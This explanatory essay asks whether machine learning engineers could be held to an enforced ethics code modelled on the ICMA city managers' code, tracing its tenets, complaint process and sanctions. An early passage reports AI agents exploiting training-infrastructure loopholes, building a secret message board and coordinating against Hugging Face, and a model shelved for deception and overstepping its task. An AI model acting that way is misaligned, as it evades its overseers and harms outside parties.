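# Could machine learning engineers have an enforced ethics code like the one for city managers?

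## City managers, machine learning engineers and professional codes

The International City/County Management Association (ICMA) is a membership body for the appointed professionals who run cities, towns and counties for elected councils. Everyone who joins accepts a code of ethics, which members first adopted in 1924, and ICMA can censure or expel a member who breaks it. Machine learning engineers, who design, train, test and deploy AI models, have no comparable system of discipline. Some belong to computing societies that have codes, but an engineer who lost that membership could keep doing the same work for the same employer.

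Events in 2026 at companies that train and release large AI models have made the question more pressing. In July, some 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents began communicating on their own, exploited loopholes in the company's training infrastructure and built a secret message board. About 700 of them then worked together against Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026). In September, OpenAI dropped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between AI's power and human control over it.

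People who want machine learning engineering to become a profession have two different complaints. The first is about standards. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, told the conference O'Sullivan covered that doctors, lawyers and architects all have codes and oversight because society learned what happens without them. The second is that engineers already know better but cannot act on it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University who wants the state to license AI engineers, argued in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that they act on the orders of companies pursuing profit. She told Gosier, in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (2026), that a recognised profession would let an engineer dissent from an order without resigning.

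There is some evidence for the second complaint. Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers and found that every participant had ethical concerns but no effective way to act on them. One engineer thought all the concerns were valid but said that "none of them get raised". Interviews like these can't show how common the pattern is, and the participants came from startups, financial services and universities as well as large technology companies. Still, if the finding holds at AI developers, teaching engineers more ethics will not help much. A code would have to let them act on their concerns without serious personal consequences.

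### The city manager's job and where it came from

In council-manager government, residents elect a council, which hires a manager to run the local government day to day. The council passes local laws, approves the budget and sets the community's goals. The manager drafts the budget, hires and dismisses staff, explains the council's options and their likely long-term consequences, and carries out the council's decisions. ICMA's *Council-Manager Form of Government* (2023), a brochure for residents, compares this to a company whose board hires a chief executive. A majority of the council can dismiss the manager at any time, subject to local law and the manager's contract.

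Council-manager government is common in American cities. According to ICMA, more than 105 million people live under it, and 48% of the roughly 7,300 municipalities with at least 2,500 residents use it. The share depends on which places are counted. ICMA's *2018 Municipal Form of Government Survey* covered roughly 11,000 places and found that 40.0% had council-manager government and 38.0% had a mayor and council. City managers also tend to stay in the occupation. Those who answered an ICMA survey had worked in it for more than 20 years on average, so a bad mark on a manager's record can affect their career for a long time.

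The job of city manager came out of a reform movement. At the start of the twentieth century, corruption was rampant in American cities, and patronage (giving public posts to political supporters) dominated municipal services. UN-Habitat's *Developing and Managing Professional Codes of Ethics* (2002), a guide for professional associations that uses ICMA as its main case, traces the 1924 code's promise to serve everyone without discrimination to that movement.

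The first city manager, though, was hired mostly because of gridlock. Richard Stillman, a professor of public administration, tells the story in a centennial history for ICMA. Staunton, Virginia, had 11,336 people, no full-time employees, and a two-chamber council whose 22 members sat on 30 committees. In 1908 the council hired Charles Ashburner, a civil engineer, to take over all its executive work. Richard Childs, a New York advertising man who campaigned against party bosses in his spare time, saw a newspaper article about Staunton. He combined its hired manager with a small elected council and promoted the plan to the rest of the country.

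The United States had 31 city managers by 1914. H. M. Hardin, newly appointed in Amarillo, Texas, wrote to two of the others about forming an association, and an invitation went out to all 31. Seventeen replied, and eight came to the meeting in Springfield, Ohio, in December. (One ICMA anniversary notice gives the date as 12 September.) The new City Managers' Association spent $105 in its first year, according to ICMA. Stillman compares the minutes to those of a Rotary meeting. Hardin told the others that he wanted his council to meet only once a month, which was often enough to get the bills and the payroll paid.

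City managers organised first and wrote a code ten years later, when they were still few enough to discuss it in one room. By ICMA's account, O. E. Carr of Dubuque, Iowa, presented the draft to 100 colleagues. Most city managers were engineers, and in 1924 fewer than 3% had a background in public administration. Stillman describes them finding out on the job that running a city required a different education from the one they had. Their history is probably relevant to claims that machine learning is too young, or its people too technical, to become a profession.

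### The engineer's job

Many teams at an AI developer help make each model. Some collect and filter the text, code and images it learns from. Others run the main training on very large numbers of chips, or adjust the model's behaviour afterwards with further training. Others build the underlying computing systems, test the model for dangerous abilities, or integrate it into products. Research staff with other job titles do much of this work, and "machine learning engineer" here includes them.

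Engineers are also moving away from writing code by hand. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a research review, describes engineers increasingly specifying what a system should do, setting limits on the AI agents that build it, and checking what the agents produce. People remain accountable in this account, and engineers "own residual risk". That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which engineer is responsible. Vlasceanu and Collins list fragmented responsibility among the obstacles they found, and an engineer's place in the technical stack determines how far they are from the people the product affects.

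It is usually clear whom to name in a complaint about a city manager's work, because a city has only one manager. It would be harder to decide whom to name in a professional complaint over the Hugging Face incident. The complaint might name the person who built the training environment with the loopholes, the person who should have been watching the agents, or the manager who decided how much monitoring the budget would cover.

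Engineers on these teams usually do not make the final decision on a release. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. It was more prone than earlier models to deception and to overstepping its task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but objected that no private company should make it.

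A board holds formal power at Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders generally. Employees also get a special class of stock, which carries a vote only "on certain limited matters".

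City managers, like engineers, do not have the final say, because the council decides policy. But a manager sees the whole organisation, advises the people who decide, and can raise objections with them directly. An engineer on one of a dozen teams may know about one serious flaw and not know what the board has heard about it. A city manager's authority is closest to that of an AI developer's chief executive.

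### Membership, certification and licence

Boddington (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some codes are backed by law, some rely on deregistration or professional discipline, and some offer only guidance. What someone can lose by breaching a code depends on whether they are bound to it by a membership, a certification or a licence.

Membership in an association is the weakest way to bind someone to a code of ethics. Members accept the code when they join and can be expelled for breaking it. ICMA's members, for example, agree to "a peer-to-peer review" of allegations against them. Computing associations also have codes for their members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, tells members to treat violations as "inconsistent with membership", according to the text reproduced in Edinburgh Napier University's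 *Professional Codes of Ethics*. BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* says that every BCS member signs a code of conduct. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, adapted its code from the ACM's. Someone expelled from one of these bodies loses the membership and anything other people make conditional on it, but does not automatically lose their job.

Certification is a voluntary credential that a private body grants and can withdraw. ICMA offers one in addition to membership, and managers who meet its requirements may call themselves ICMA Credentialed Managers. BCS now recognises AI expertise in its Chartered IT Professional standard. ARTiBA, a commercial certifier of AI practitioners, lists permanent revocation among its penalties. People who lose a certification can still do the work, so the loss matters little unless employers ask for the certificate.

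A licence is different because the law bars people without one from doing certain work. Engineers in fields such as construction often need one, and *The Engineer's Dilemma* (2025), a review of machine learning in construction, describes licensing boards that enforce both ethics codes and technical standards. An engineer who loses a licence may no longer do the licensed work for any employer under that board's authority.

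Neither city managers nor machine learning engineers need a licence. ICMA is worth studying here largely because it gained whatever influence it has over its members without the power to forbid anyone to work.

### A profession's code and a company's code

ICMA has both a professional code and a workplace code. Its Code of Ethics binds members in whatever city or county employs them. Its workplace Code of Conduct deals with situations that come up on the job under the association's own policies. In it, ICMA advises a person with questions to "ask your manager" or contact one of the listed resources, which is sensible for a question about an expenses claim but less useful when the manager is the problem.

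It is more useful to classify codes by who controls them than by their titles. UN-Habitat distinguishes codes of ethics, which state principles and values, from codes of conduct, which prescribe behaviour, but it acknowledges that people use the terms interchangeably and that ICMA's code is a hybrid. An employer writes and interprets its own code, and can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. The heaviest penalty it can impose is dismissal, after which the engineer may well join a competitor with no public record of what happened. A profession's code still applies when a member changes jobs, and people outside the employer decide whether the member broke it. In principle, an engineer could therefore cite it when refusing an employer's order.

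Some documents with "code of conduct" in the title do not bind practitioners. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which the company wrote to set out how models should behave. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, described it as a guide to developing Microsoft's models in 2027 and beyond.

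### The parts of an enforced code

Writing an ethics code is easier than enforcing it. ICMA gave itself the power to expel members in 1924, yet by UN-Habitat's account it enforced the code quietly for nearly four decades, turning some managers away and pressing others to resign. The University of Oxford's *Professional codes of ethics* includes a warning that publicly visible codes may become "mere window dressing". A code tends to become ineffective in this way if any one of several parts is missing.

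An enforced code first needs a text and a way to change it. ICMA's members vote on the twelve principles, or tenets, while its Executive Board can revise the guidelines that explain them. The code also needs people who are bound by it, since an association can't expel someone who never joined. Someone then has to see the conduct and be willing to report it, and the complaint needs evidence. Much of the evidence about a city manager is in budgets, contracts and council minutes that any resident can ask to see, whereas an AI developer keeps its training records private. Finally, the body needs judges who understand the work and whom the accused will accept as fair, and ICMA uses fellow members for this.

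Enforcement also requires a sanction that hurts, and an association without licensing power depends on employers who care about its findings. ICMA can publish a finding against a manager, but only a council can decline to hire that manager. According to ICMA, some councils use employment agreements that hold the manager to its code, so a breach can also become a matter between the manager and the employer.

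## What the ICMA code requires and what has changed since 1924

The ICMA code, which a council can write into a manager's contract, is short. Most of its twelve tenets are a single sentence, and ICMA attaches 35 guidelines to the tenets. Twenty-six of those guidelines belong to three tenets, on personal integrity, political activity and private gain. The two tenets on advising elected officials and carrying out their decisions have no guidelines.

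ICMA's *Code of Ethics* requires members who work for a local government in any capacity to follow all twelve tenets. Students, elected officials, full retirees and members in the private sector or in state or federal agencies need to follow only Tenets 1 and 3. Tenet 1 states a belief in professional management, and it is hard to imagine what conduct would break it, so Tenet 3 is effectively the only rule for these members.

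### What the tenets cover

Tenet 3 requires "the highest standards of ethical conduct and integrity" in public, professional and personal relationships, which is vague. Its twelve guidelines are much more specific, and some protect managers from one another more than they protect residents. A member's résumé must be complete and accurate. Someone who has formally accepted a job must take it up unless the employer fundamentally changes the terms, and a chief administrator should normally stay at least two years. Members should not have romantic relationships with elected officials, or with employees they report to or supervise. They should not pursue a post until the person holding it has announced a departure or the employer has told that person to leave.

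Tenet 12 covers private gain. Members may not accept a gift if someone could reasonably infer that the giver meant to influence them, and ICMA counts meals, travel and gift cards as gifts. They should avoid investments that conflict with their duties, though they may own a tiny stake in a listed company. They may not disclose confidential information they acquired on the job. Information that anyone could get through a public records request does not count as confidential, but this exception would rarely apply at a private company.

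Tenets 2, 4 and 9 are about serving the whole community. Members should tell officials how a decision is likely to affect residents, propose ways to reduce disparities, and remove barriers that keep people from taking part in local government. Tenets 8 and 11 cover competence and staff. Members should assess their own skills every year, help others develop theirs, and manage personnel fairly. Tenet 8 creates a duty to improve but sets no minimum standard, so it would be difficult to use against a manager who tries hard but is still bad at the job.

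### How Tenet 7 becomes a rule someone can break

Tenet 7 clearly requires members to stay out of elections for the council that employs them. They must also refrain from political activities that "undermine public confidence in professional administrators", but two honest managers could easily disagree about whether a small donation in a Senate race does that.

The guidelines settle most such arguments. Members may vote, but they may not run for office, endorse or give money to a candidate, circulate or sign a candidate's petition, or help with fundraising. The ban covers city, county, school, special district, state and federal offices. ICMA said in an advice column that even a tiny donation counts, because it is a public statement of support for the candidate, and that members should also avoid attending a private campaign fundraising party as a guest.

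This makes a complaint much easier to decide. ICMA can check whether a manager gave money to a candidate, possibly from campaign finance records, without having to measure public confidence. A sanction still formally rests on the tenet, so ICMA has to find that the member's conduct did not uphold the tenet's principle. Members can see from the guideline in advance how ICMA will read that principle.

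Members may still take part in some political activity. They may help the council present a bond issue or an annexation before a referendum, and help prepare material explaining the form of government before residents vote on it. Since 2013 a guideline has also allowed them to speak up on public issues they care about personally, as long as this does not conflict with their official duties. Applying that condition also takes judgement, so the guidelines make Tenet 7 less vague but still leave some of it open to interpretation.

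The verbs in the guidelines also affect how binding they are. According to ICMA, the guidelines changed in 2002 to make clear that members "shall" not run for office. Other guidelines use "should". ICMA only "encourages" members to report a colleague's possible violation, so keeping quiet is apparently not a breach.

ICMA began a full review of the code in 2013, starting with Tenet 7. ICMA (2025) explained that ten years of data had shown political activity to be the largest source of members' questions and of ethics violations, leaving aside illegal conduct. Managers may find politics tempting, or a precise rule may produce more findings because breaches are easier to identify. The data ICMA described can't distinguish between these explanations.

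### Who decides, and who carries it out

Under Tenet 5, members submit policy proposals to elected officials, give them facts and professional advice about the options, and work with them to set goals. Under Tenet 6, elected officials are accountable to the community for their decisions, and members are responsible for carrying them out.

If a council wants to cut a bus route that mostly serves a poor neighbourhood, the manager should explain what residents would lose, and should probably propose an alternative. If the council votes for the cut anyway, the manager has to carry it out. Quietly keeping the buses running would break Tenet 6, however good the manager's reasons.

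The code gives much less help to a manager who thinks a lawful decision is seriously wrong. Until 2020, Tenet 5 required members to "uphold and implement" the policies that elected officials adopted. ICMA has since removed "uphold," which arguably leaves more room to disagree, but no guideline explains when a member may refuse. The manager could resign, but ICMA's examples of acceptable reasons for leaving before two years are up do not include disagreement over policy. They include cases where the employer broke its commitments on conditions of employment, the manager lost a vote of confidence, or the manager had significant personal issues.

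Tenet 10 requires members to oppose interference with their professional responsibilities. Its guideline puts them in charge of personnel and operating decisions to the extent that the local charter or state law gives them that role. The law therefore sets the boundary between council and manager, and the code adds a professional duty to defend it. The council can cut a bus route, for example, but it should not usually tell the manager which driver to dismiss.

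Managers do seem to use this tenet. When ICMA revised it, the first draft referred to defending the integrity of the profession and of council-manager government through "equitable public service". Only 62% of survey respondents approved. Some thought the language was too weak for a tenet that members frequently cite to their governing bodies. Others disliked the word "equitable", or pointed out that not all members work under the council-manager form. The Committee on Professional Conduct, the board committee that also decides ethics cases, rewrote the draft. Support rose to 70% in the next survey, and 87% of those voting approved the new text in 2025.

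That episode is directly relevant to the complaint that engineers have ethical concerns but no way to act on them. Managers evidently thought a professional rule was worth having in an argument with an employer, and they wanted it stronger. ICMA's account of the revision doesn't include how often councils back down when a manager cites the tenet.

### How much of the 1924 code survives

ICMA's *2024 Marks 100 Years of Ethical Conduct in the Profession* (2024) called the code's principles "timeless" and listed about ten that date from the first version, including integrity, political neutrality and seeking no favour from a public position. The claim is true of only some of them.

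The rule against private gain has clearly survived. The 1924 code, which had thirteen articles, called it dishonest to profit from confidential information or from the misuse of public time. Tenet 12 still used very similar wording nine decades later. Members replaced that wording in April 2015, by 2,144 votes to 152 according to ICMA, mainly because it had become archaic. The duty to serve everyone without discrimination also survives, in Tenet 4.

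The 1924 code, as UN-Habitat quotes it, already called for managers to "decline to submit to dictation" in matters that were solely their responsibility. ICMA traces Tenet 10, which covers this independence, to the 1938 code.

The rule on political neutrality has been much less continuous. In 1924 it was, as ICMA quotes it, that "No City Manager should take an active part in politics". Members removed it in 1938, and it did not return until 1972. ICMA has also written that neutrality was in every version of the code, which contradicts its own history of the text. It may have been referring to the 1938 code's description of the manager as "in no sense a political leader", but that describes the job and would not have stopped a manager from giving money to a candidate.

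The rule that came back in 1972 was also narrower than today's. Besides council elections, it covered only partisan activities that would impair a manager's performance. In 1998, after members had become more politically active, they voted to extend it to all political activities that undermine public confidence in the profession.

The manager's role in policy has changed as well. The 1938 code emphasised administration. By 1952 the manager was "a community leader" who submitted policy proposals to the council, although the code also advised against public conflict with the council on controversial issues. Today's manager helps set the community's goals. The first code had managers give the council credit for policy decisions. Elected officials were still "entitled to the credit" for policies until 2020, but the code now makes them accountable for those policies instead.

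The code has dropped two other commitments. The 1924 version required managers to promote the council-manager plan, and ICMA removed that requirement in 1969, when it opened membership to managers working under other forms of government. The second commitment was hiring on merit, which was added in 1938 in response to political, religious and racial favouritism. In 2023 members removed the word "merit" from Tenet 11 and kept "fairness and impartiality". ICMA presents this as a change of emphasis, and 89% of survey respondents supported it, but a member who thought merit was the point of the tenet could reasonably disagree.

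The part of the code that has lasted is therefore smaller than ICMA's centennial list. It consists of honesty, a ban on private profit, service to the whole community, and a division of work in which the council decides policy and the manager runs the administration.

### How members change the text

Under the ICMA constitution, the Executive Board can propose an amendment to the code, as can 5% of the voting members by petition. The board can return a petition that conflicts with the rest of the code or the constitution, but the petitioners may revise and resubmit it. An amendment passes with a majority of the votes cast, with no minimum turnout. The voters are mostly chief administrators and their senior assistants, along with affiliate members who hold an appointed local government post and have five years of both service and membership. Students must follow Tenets 1 and 3 but cannot vote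 on them.

Guidelines need no ballot, and the board usually revises them on the recommendation of the Committee on Professional Conduct.

By ICMA's count, members changed the tenets only seven times in the code's first 90 years. They changed them seven more times between 2015 and 2025, during a review of all twelve tenets that ICMA had begun in 2013. The review left only Tenet 7's wording unchanged.

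The changes passed by large majorities. In the 2023 vote on Tenets 1, 4, 9 and 11, ICMA (2023) counted 2,544 ballots, and each change won between 84% and 87% approval. In 2025, the new Tenet 8 received 95%, the highest approval in ICMA's online voting history, and Tenet 10 received 87%.

Turnout, however, was low. The 2023 figure of 31.62% was a record for online voting at ICMA, and a 2020 vote on the constitution drew only 24%, according to ICMA. Only about 27% of eligible members voted for the new Tenet 1 in 2023. Before that vote, more than 600 members attended feedback sessions on the text and more than 2,000 answered a survey. Most members probably accept the code without taking much part in writing it.

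### Why the core has lasted

The most likely explanation is that the code deals with how managers behave and work with elected officials, and hardly at all with what a city should do. No tenet sets a standard for drinking water, police staffing, municipal debt or road design. The managers who adopted the first code were mostly engineers, but they kept engineering out of it. The same principle covers a gift from a paving contractor in 1924 and a gift from a software vendor today, so nobody had to update it when cities bought computers.

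The working relationship between council and manager has also stayed much the same. Members had to rewrite the parts of the code that depended on things that did change. They dropped the tie to one form of government in 1969, the male pronouns in 1976 and the word "municipal" in 1995.

If this explanation is right, proposals closer to the content of policy should be more divisive, and there is a little evidence that they are. The 2023 guideline on equity, under which members should propose ways to eliminate disparities, had 75% support in the survey, the lowest ICMA reported for any proposal in that round. The word "equitable" was also a problem in the first draft of Tenet 10. But 75% is still a large majority, and the draft had other problems.

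The tenets' vagueness must also have helped them last. A tenet that requires integrity in all relationships can stay the same through almost any change in what people think integrity involves, especially when a board can revise the guideline under it. UN-Habitat noted that ICMA revised its guidelines and enforcement rules more often than the code itself. In 2004, for instance, ICMA added a reference to sexual orientation to its guideline on fair personnel practices without changing the tenet above it.

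The drawback of this stability is that a manager can give honest advice, refuse every gift, stay out of every campaign and then efficiently carry out a lawful decision that seriously harms residents, all without breaking the code. City managers can leave that problem to the voters, who can remove the council at the next election, but the public cannot vote out the executives of an AI developer.

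## How ICMA handles a complaint, from filing to sanction

ICMA replaced the quiet enforcement of its early decades with a formal procedure. UN-Habitat links the change to a growing number of complaints and to one member's case that drew attention. ICMA suspended him while he awaited trial for bribery, then publicly censured him for blatant political activity, and finally expelled him. By then, other members wanted enforcement to be visible.

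Sources disagree about when ICMA created its enforcement system. UN-Habitat's guide says ICMA set up the Committee on Professional Conduct and adopted its first rules of procedure in 1962. ICMA now says its board first adopted the rules in 1972. *Upholding Ethical Conduct in Public Professional Organizations*, Benavides and Dicke's study of two decades of ICMA discipline, also dates the creation of an enforcement body to 1972.

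The first version of the rules probably dates from 1962. The UN-Habitat guide, which ICMA's ethics adviser helped with, describes a change to the association's constitution that year and says ICMA added guidelines to the tenets separately, in 1972. The board may well have rewritten the rules to go with the new guidelines, which would explain why ICMA gives the later date. The board adopted the current version in May 2026.

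### Who can complain, and about whom

Under current ICMA rules, any current member of ICMA or of a state or national managers' association can file a complaint. Anyone else needs first-hand knowledge of the conduct, as the manager's employees or a council representative might have. The complaint must be written, signed, and backed by documents, and the person filing it must attest that it is accurate. A member who maliciously files a false complaint may be breaking the code.

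Complainants can ask ICMA to keep their names from the accused manager. ICMA will try, but it will disclose a name if the law requires it or if the committee decides it can't reach an informed result otherwise. That is a serious risk for someone complaining about their own boss. In its rules, ICMA says it will not tolerate retaliation and may call in the police or go to court, but it can't give a fired complainant their job back.

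ICMA's staff screen complaints by checking whether the documents support the allegation and whether the conduct, if proven, would break the code. If they can't tell whether the conduct would break the code, the committee decides. Only about 35% of complaints received between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 met the criteria for a review, according to ICMA (2025), a discussion guide for members.

ICMA staff never file complaints, because ICMA considers it a conflict of interest for the people who run the process to be complainants in it. If a newspaper reports that a manager has been taking gifts from a contractor, ICMA does nothing until someone eligible files a complaint. ICMA acts without a complaint only when it receives documentation that a court has found a member guilty, after a trial, of a crime that also violates the code. It must then suspend that person's membership, and the committee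 can either open a review or wait for the appeals to finish.

The rules also limit whose conduct ICMA can examine:

- It has no power over managers who never joined.
- It can take up a new complaint against a former member only if that person agrees in writing, although nobody can rejoin with a complaint outstanding.
- Members who work outside local government answer only for Tenets 1 and 3.
- Conduct more than five years old is out of reach unless the member concealed it.

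Resigning doesn't stop a review that has already begun. Until 2026, members who resigned gave up the right to a hearing or an appeal, but the new rules let them keep it.

State associations can cover some of the people ICMA can't, and ICMA offers its rules as a model for cases in which the accused belongs only to the state association. Florida's association of city and county managers reported that it had revised its bylaws to put all its members under the ICMA code and had adopted its own formal rules for investigating complaints (FCCMA, 2026).

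### How the committee reaches a decision

If a complaint passes the screening, ICMA sends it to the accused member with the supporting documents, a list of the tenets at issue and specific questions. The member has 30 days to answer. The case then goes to the Committee on Professional Conduct, which consists of at least three members of ICMA's Executive Board and, according to a flow chart from ICMA (2026), at most six. The committee must presume that the member behaved ethically until the facts prove otherwise.

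The reply often settles the facts, because the member admits the conduct or has already pleaded guilty to it in court. If it doesn't, the committee asks the president of the state association to appoint a fact-finding committee of at least three ICMA members. Outsiders can't serve, since ICMA has no way to hold them to confidentiality. The fact-finders offer the accused a meeting, interview witnesses, collect public documents and report within 60 days, unless they get an extension. They do not say whether the accused broke the code. The accused gets a copy of the report and has 15 days to comment.

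It is sensible to have people who know the state gather the facts and people who may never have met the manager judge them. But the process depends heavily on public records. Although ICMA tells members to cooperate, it is a private association and can't subpoena a reluctant witness or a city's personnel files.

Fact-finding committees are also fairly rare. ICMA worked with 18 of them in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and completed 100 reviews in the same period, so it apparently decides most cases from written documents.

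When the committee has enough facts, it can close the case, issue a private censure or recommend a public one. A decision to close is final. A member who receives a private censure has 15 days to ask the committee to reconsider based on new information, or to appeal to the full board. A member facing public censure can first ask for a hearing with the committee. The case then goes to the board whether or not the member contests it, because only the board can censure someone publicly.

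The board hears cases in closed session. The accused may bring a lawyer at their own expense, cross-examine any complainant who testifies, and spend up to 20 minutes presenting a defence. Legal rules of evidence don't apply. The board can dismiss the case or change the sanction, but it can't increase the sanction unless new documents show that the violation was worse than the committee knew. It must decide within five days. One weakness is that the committee recommending the censure is drawn from the board that votes on it, though anyone with a conflict of interest must stand aside.

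ICMA's public guidance says most complaints are resolved in about six months, while its 2025 discussion guide said the process usually takes six to twelve months.

Members can ask ICMA for confidential advice before they act. Staff answered 212 inquiries in fiscal year 2021 and 129 in fiscal year 2025, far more than the number of reviews they handled. Their advice does not bind the committee, but the committee may consider it when choosing a penalty.

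### The sanctions

| Sanction | What it does | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Private censure | A confidential letter says the member broke the code and warns that a repeat may bring something worse | The committee, or the board on appeal |
| Public censure | ICMA names the member and describes the violation to its membership, the local governing body and the press | The board |
| Suspension | The member loses membership for up to five years but must still follow the code | The board, with a public censure |
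| Expulsion or permanent bar | The member loses membership, or a former member can't return | The board, with a public censure |
| Credential revocation | The member loses the title of ICMA Credentialed Manager or Credentialed Candidate | The board, with a public censure |

The committee and the board consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was, whether the member had broken the code before, how senior the member was, and how the conduct affected public trust. The 2026 rules also mention "self-reflection", which presumably favours members who admit they were wrong.

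When ICMA censures a manager privately, it tells the state association's president and, if the complainant is a member, the complainant. It tells any other complainant only that it considered and resolved the matter and took no public action. A council member who complains about the council's own manager could therefore never learn that ICMA had found against the manager. The secrecy must make it easier for members to accept being judged by their peers, and it probably suits a first offence such as a small campaign donation. But it also keeps most of ICMA's findings from anyone thinking of hiring the managers involved.

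### A case from Wisconsin

ICMA publishes too little about individual cases for outsiders to follow every step, but a public censure shows the outline of the process. Deanna Alexander was the administrator of Newburg, Wisconsin, when she ran for a seat on the Milwaukee County Board of Supervisors and won. According to ICMA (2022), she set up a campaign committee, raised money, distributed campaign material that mentioned her job, and received an endorsement.

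ICMA did not say who complained. The complainant must have found documents easily, since election campaigns are public. The staff's screening question was also easy to answer, because a guideline under Tenet 7 says members shall not run for office. Alexander would then have had her chance to reply. ICMA worked with a fact-finding committee in Wisconsin during fiscal year 2022, but it did not identify the member concerned, and Alexander's case may not have needed a committee.

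The Committee on Professional Conduct recommended a public censure, and the board approved it on 16 September 2022. ICMA published Alexander's name, her employer and what she had done. It did not suspend or expel her, and she had already won the election.

Other members who ran for office received different penalties. In fiscal year 2024, ICMA suspended a town manager who had run for mayor in his home community, backed another candidate and behaved badly in person and online. It publicly censured a member who won a school board seat and kept it. A year later it only privately censured a member who had won a judicial post, possibly because that person then left local government. These differences may be justified, but ICMA's summaries are only a sentence or two long and don't explain them, so members can only guess at a penalty from past cases.

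### What ICMA punishes

The yearly figures come from *Promoting Ethics in Local Government*, ICMA's review of its ethics work. ICMA made the fiscal 2026 edition part of its general annual report.

| Fiscal year | Complaints received | Reviews opened | Reviews completed | Private censures | Public censures, with or without a further sanction | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not given | not given | 34 | 13 | 7 | 14 |
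| 2022 | 62 | 24 | 20 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 79 | 25 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 2024 | not given | not given | 30 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| 2025 | not given | not given | 32 | 9 | 1 | 22 |

Many reviews open in one year and finish in the next. Over the five years, ICMA completed 132 reviews and found a violation in 70, 49 of which ended in a private censure. Sanctions halved between 2021 and 2025, but this may not be a trend, because the yearly totals vary widely. ICMA sanctioned four members in fiscal year 2018 and, according to its *2019 Ethics Program Report*, 24 the next year.

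Benavides and Dicke give a longer view. They counted public censures in ICMA's newsletters from 1990 to 2009 and got the figures for private censures from its ethics director. They found 79 public censures and 106 private ones, or 185 cases in 20 years. ICMA had nearly 9,000 members around the end of that period, so in a typical year it sanctioned about one member in a thousand. The 185 cases involved 243 violations of particular tenets, because one case can break several. (The paper's text at one point calls these 243 censures, which is a slip.)

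Political activity was one of the most common reasons for a private censure. Tenet 7, which covers it, accounted for 30 of the 110 violations in private cases but only 7 of the 133 in public ones. Misuse of funds or property was more common in public cases, where it accounted for 33 violations, compared with 11 in private cases. ICMA seems to consider a warning enough for a manager who supports a candidate, but to think the public should know when a manager takes public money.

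Political cases are still common, making up seven of the ten sanctions that ICMA reported for fiscal year 2025. The one public censure went to a manager who used a village phone to send employees a link to the mayor's nominating petition and a village vehicle to deliver paper copies. In a less serious case in fiscal year 2024, ICMA privately censured a manager for giving $100 to a candidate for local office. Benavides and Dicke point out that election activity is easy to see and report. A manager who gives the council slanted advice is much harder to catch.

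False credentials are less common. Benavides and Dicke's tables list 11 violations involving credentials in private cases and five in public ones, plus 13 for falsified public documents. In a milder, more recent case from fiscal year 2022, ICMA privately censured a member who had left several things out of a job application, apparently by accident, and who withdrew when the employer asked about them.

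One manager pleaded guilty to felony misuse of a city credit card and received a 90-day jail sentence, according to ICMA's report for fiscal year 2024. He had accepted a $300,000 severance package without disclosing that he still owed the city for personal charges. In cases like this, a court has usually ruled on the conduct before ICMA acts. A judgment in this manager's civil case had already barred him from ever holding public office.

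ICMA also punishes managers for leaving a job too soon. In fiscal year 2021, it privately censured three chief administrators who had left after seven, fifteen and eighteen months without an acceptable reason. Two years later it censured two more, who had reported themselves. It publicly censured a manager who, six days after signing an employment agreement, wrote to a nearby town to express interest in working there. These rules protect councils from being left without a manager, and members seem to support them enough that some report themselves.

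Many of the remaining cases involve personal behaviour, including drunk driving, harassment and affairs with subordinates. ICMA expelled Peter Lear, a former city manager of North Port, Florida, over a relationship with a subordinate that he disclosed to the governing body only after it had ended (ICMA, 2020). ICMA publicly censured another manager after he accidentally fired a gun in his city hall office.

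Benavides and Dicke found no violations of Tenets 5, 6 or 8 in the 20 years, and ICMA's reports for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 don't list any either. Those tenets cover most of the job: advising the council, carrying out its decisions and keeping up professional skills. City managers presumably do sometimes give terrible advice, but a council can dismiss a manager for that without asking ICMA, and a panel of managers from other cities would have trouble proving that the advice was unethical and not merely wrong. In practice, ICMA enforces a code about honesty, politics and personal conduct. An ethics body that copied it would have little experience to draw on in judging whether an engineer had tested a model properly.

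One case should also worry anyone who hopes a professional code would protect dissent. In fiscal year 2022, ICMA privately censured a recently retired manager who had written to a newspaper about his concerns with his former organisation. The committee accepted that members have a right to voice opinions but said they must balance it against their duty not to undermine confidence in a colleague. It may have had good reasons for the decision, since a former manager can make a successor's job miserable. But ICMA didn't say in its summary whether the concerns were justified, which would matter a great deal if the letter had been about the safety of an AI model.

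### Why ICMA restricted complaints from outsiders

Before May 2026, ICMA accepted complaints from any source, and the complainant could be completely anonymous. The committee wanted to change this because it was getting more complaints from non-members who it thought might not share ICMA's motives. Jessica Cowles, ICMA's ethics director, wrote that complaints had become "a weapon in the arsenal of an increasingly polarized society".

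The draft that ICMA showed members in 2025 would have accepted complaints from non-members only if they were whistleblowers directly affected by the conduct. The final rule is less strict, so an employee who saw a manager falsify a document can complain even if it did not affect them. It is less clear whether a resident who saw the manager do something improper at a public meeting can complain. The resident also has first-hand knowledge, but the rule's examples are all people who work with the manager.

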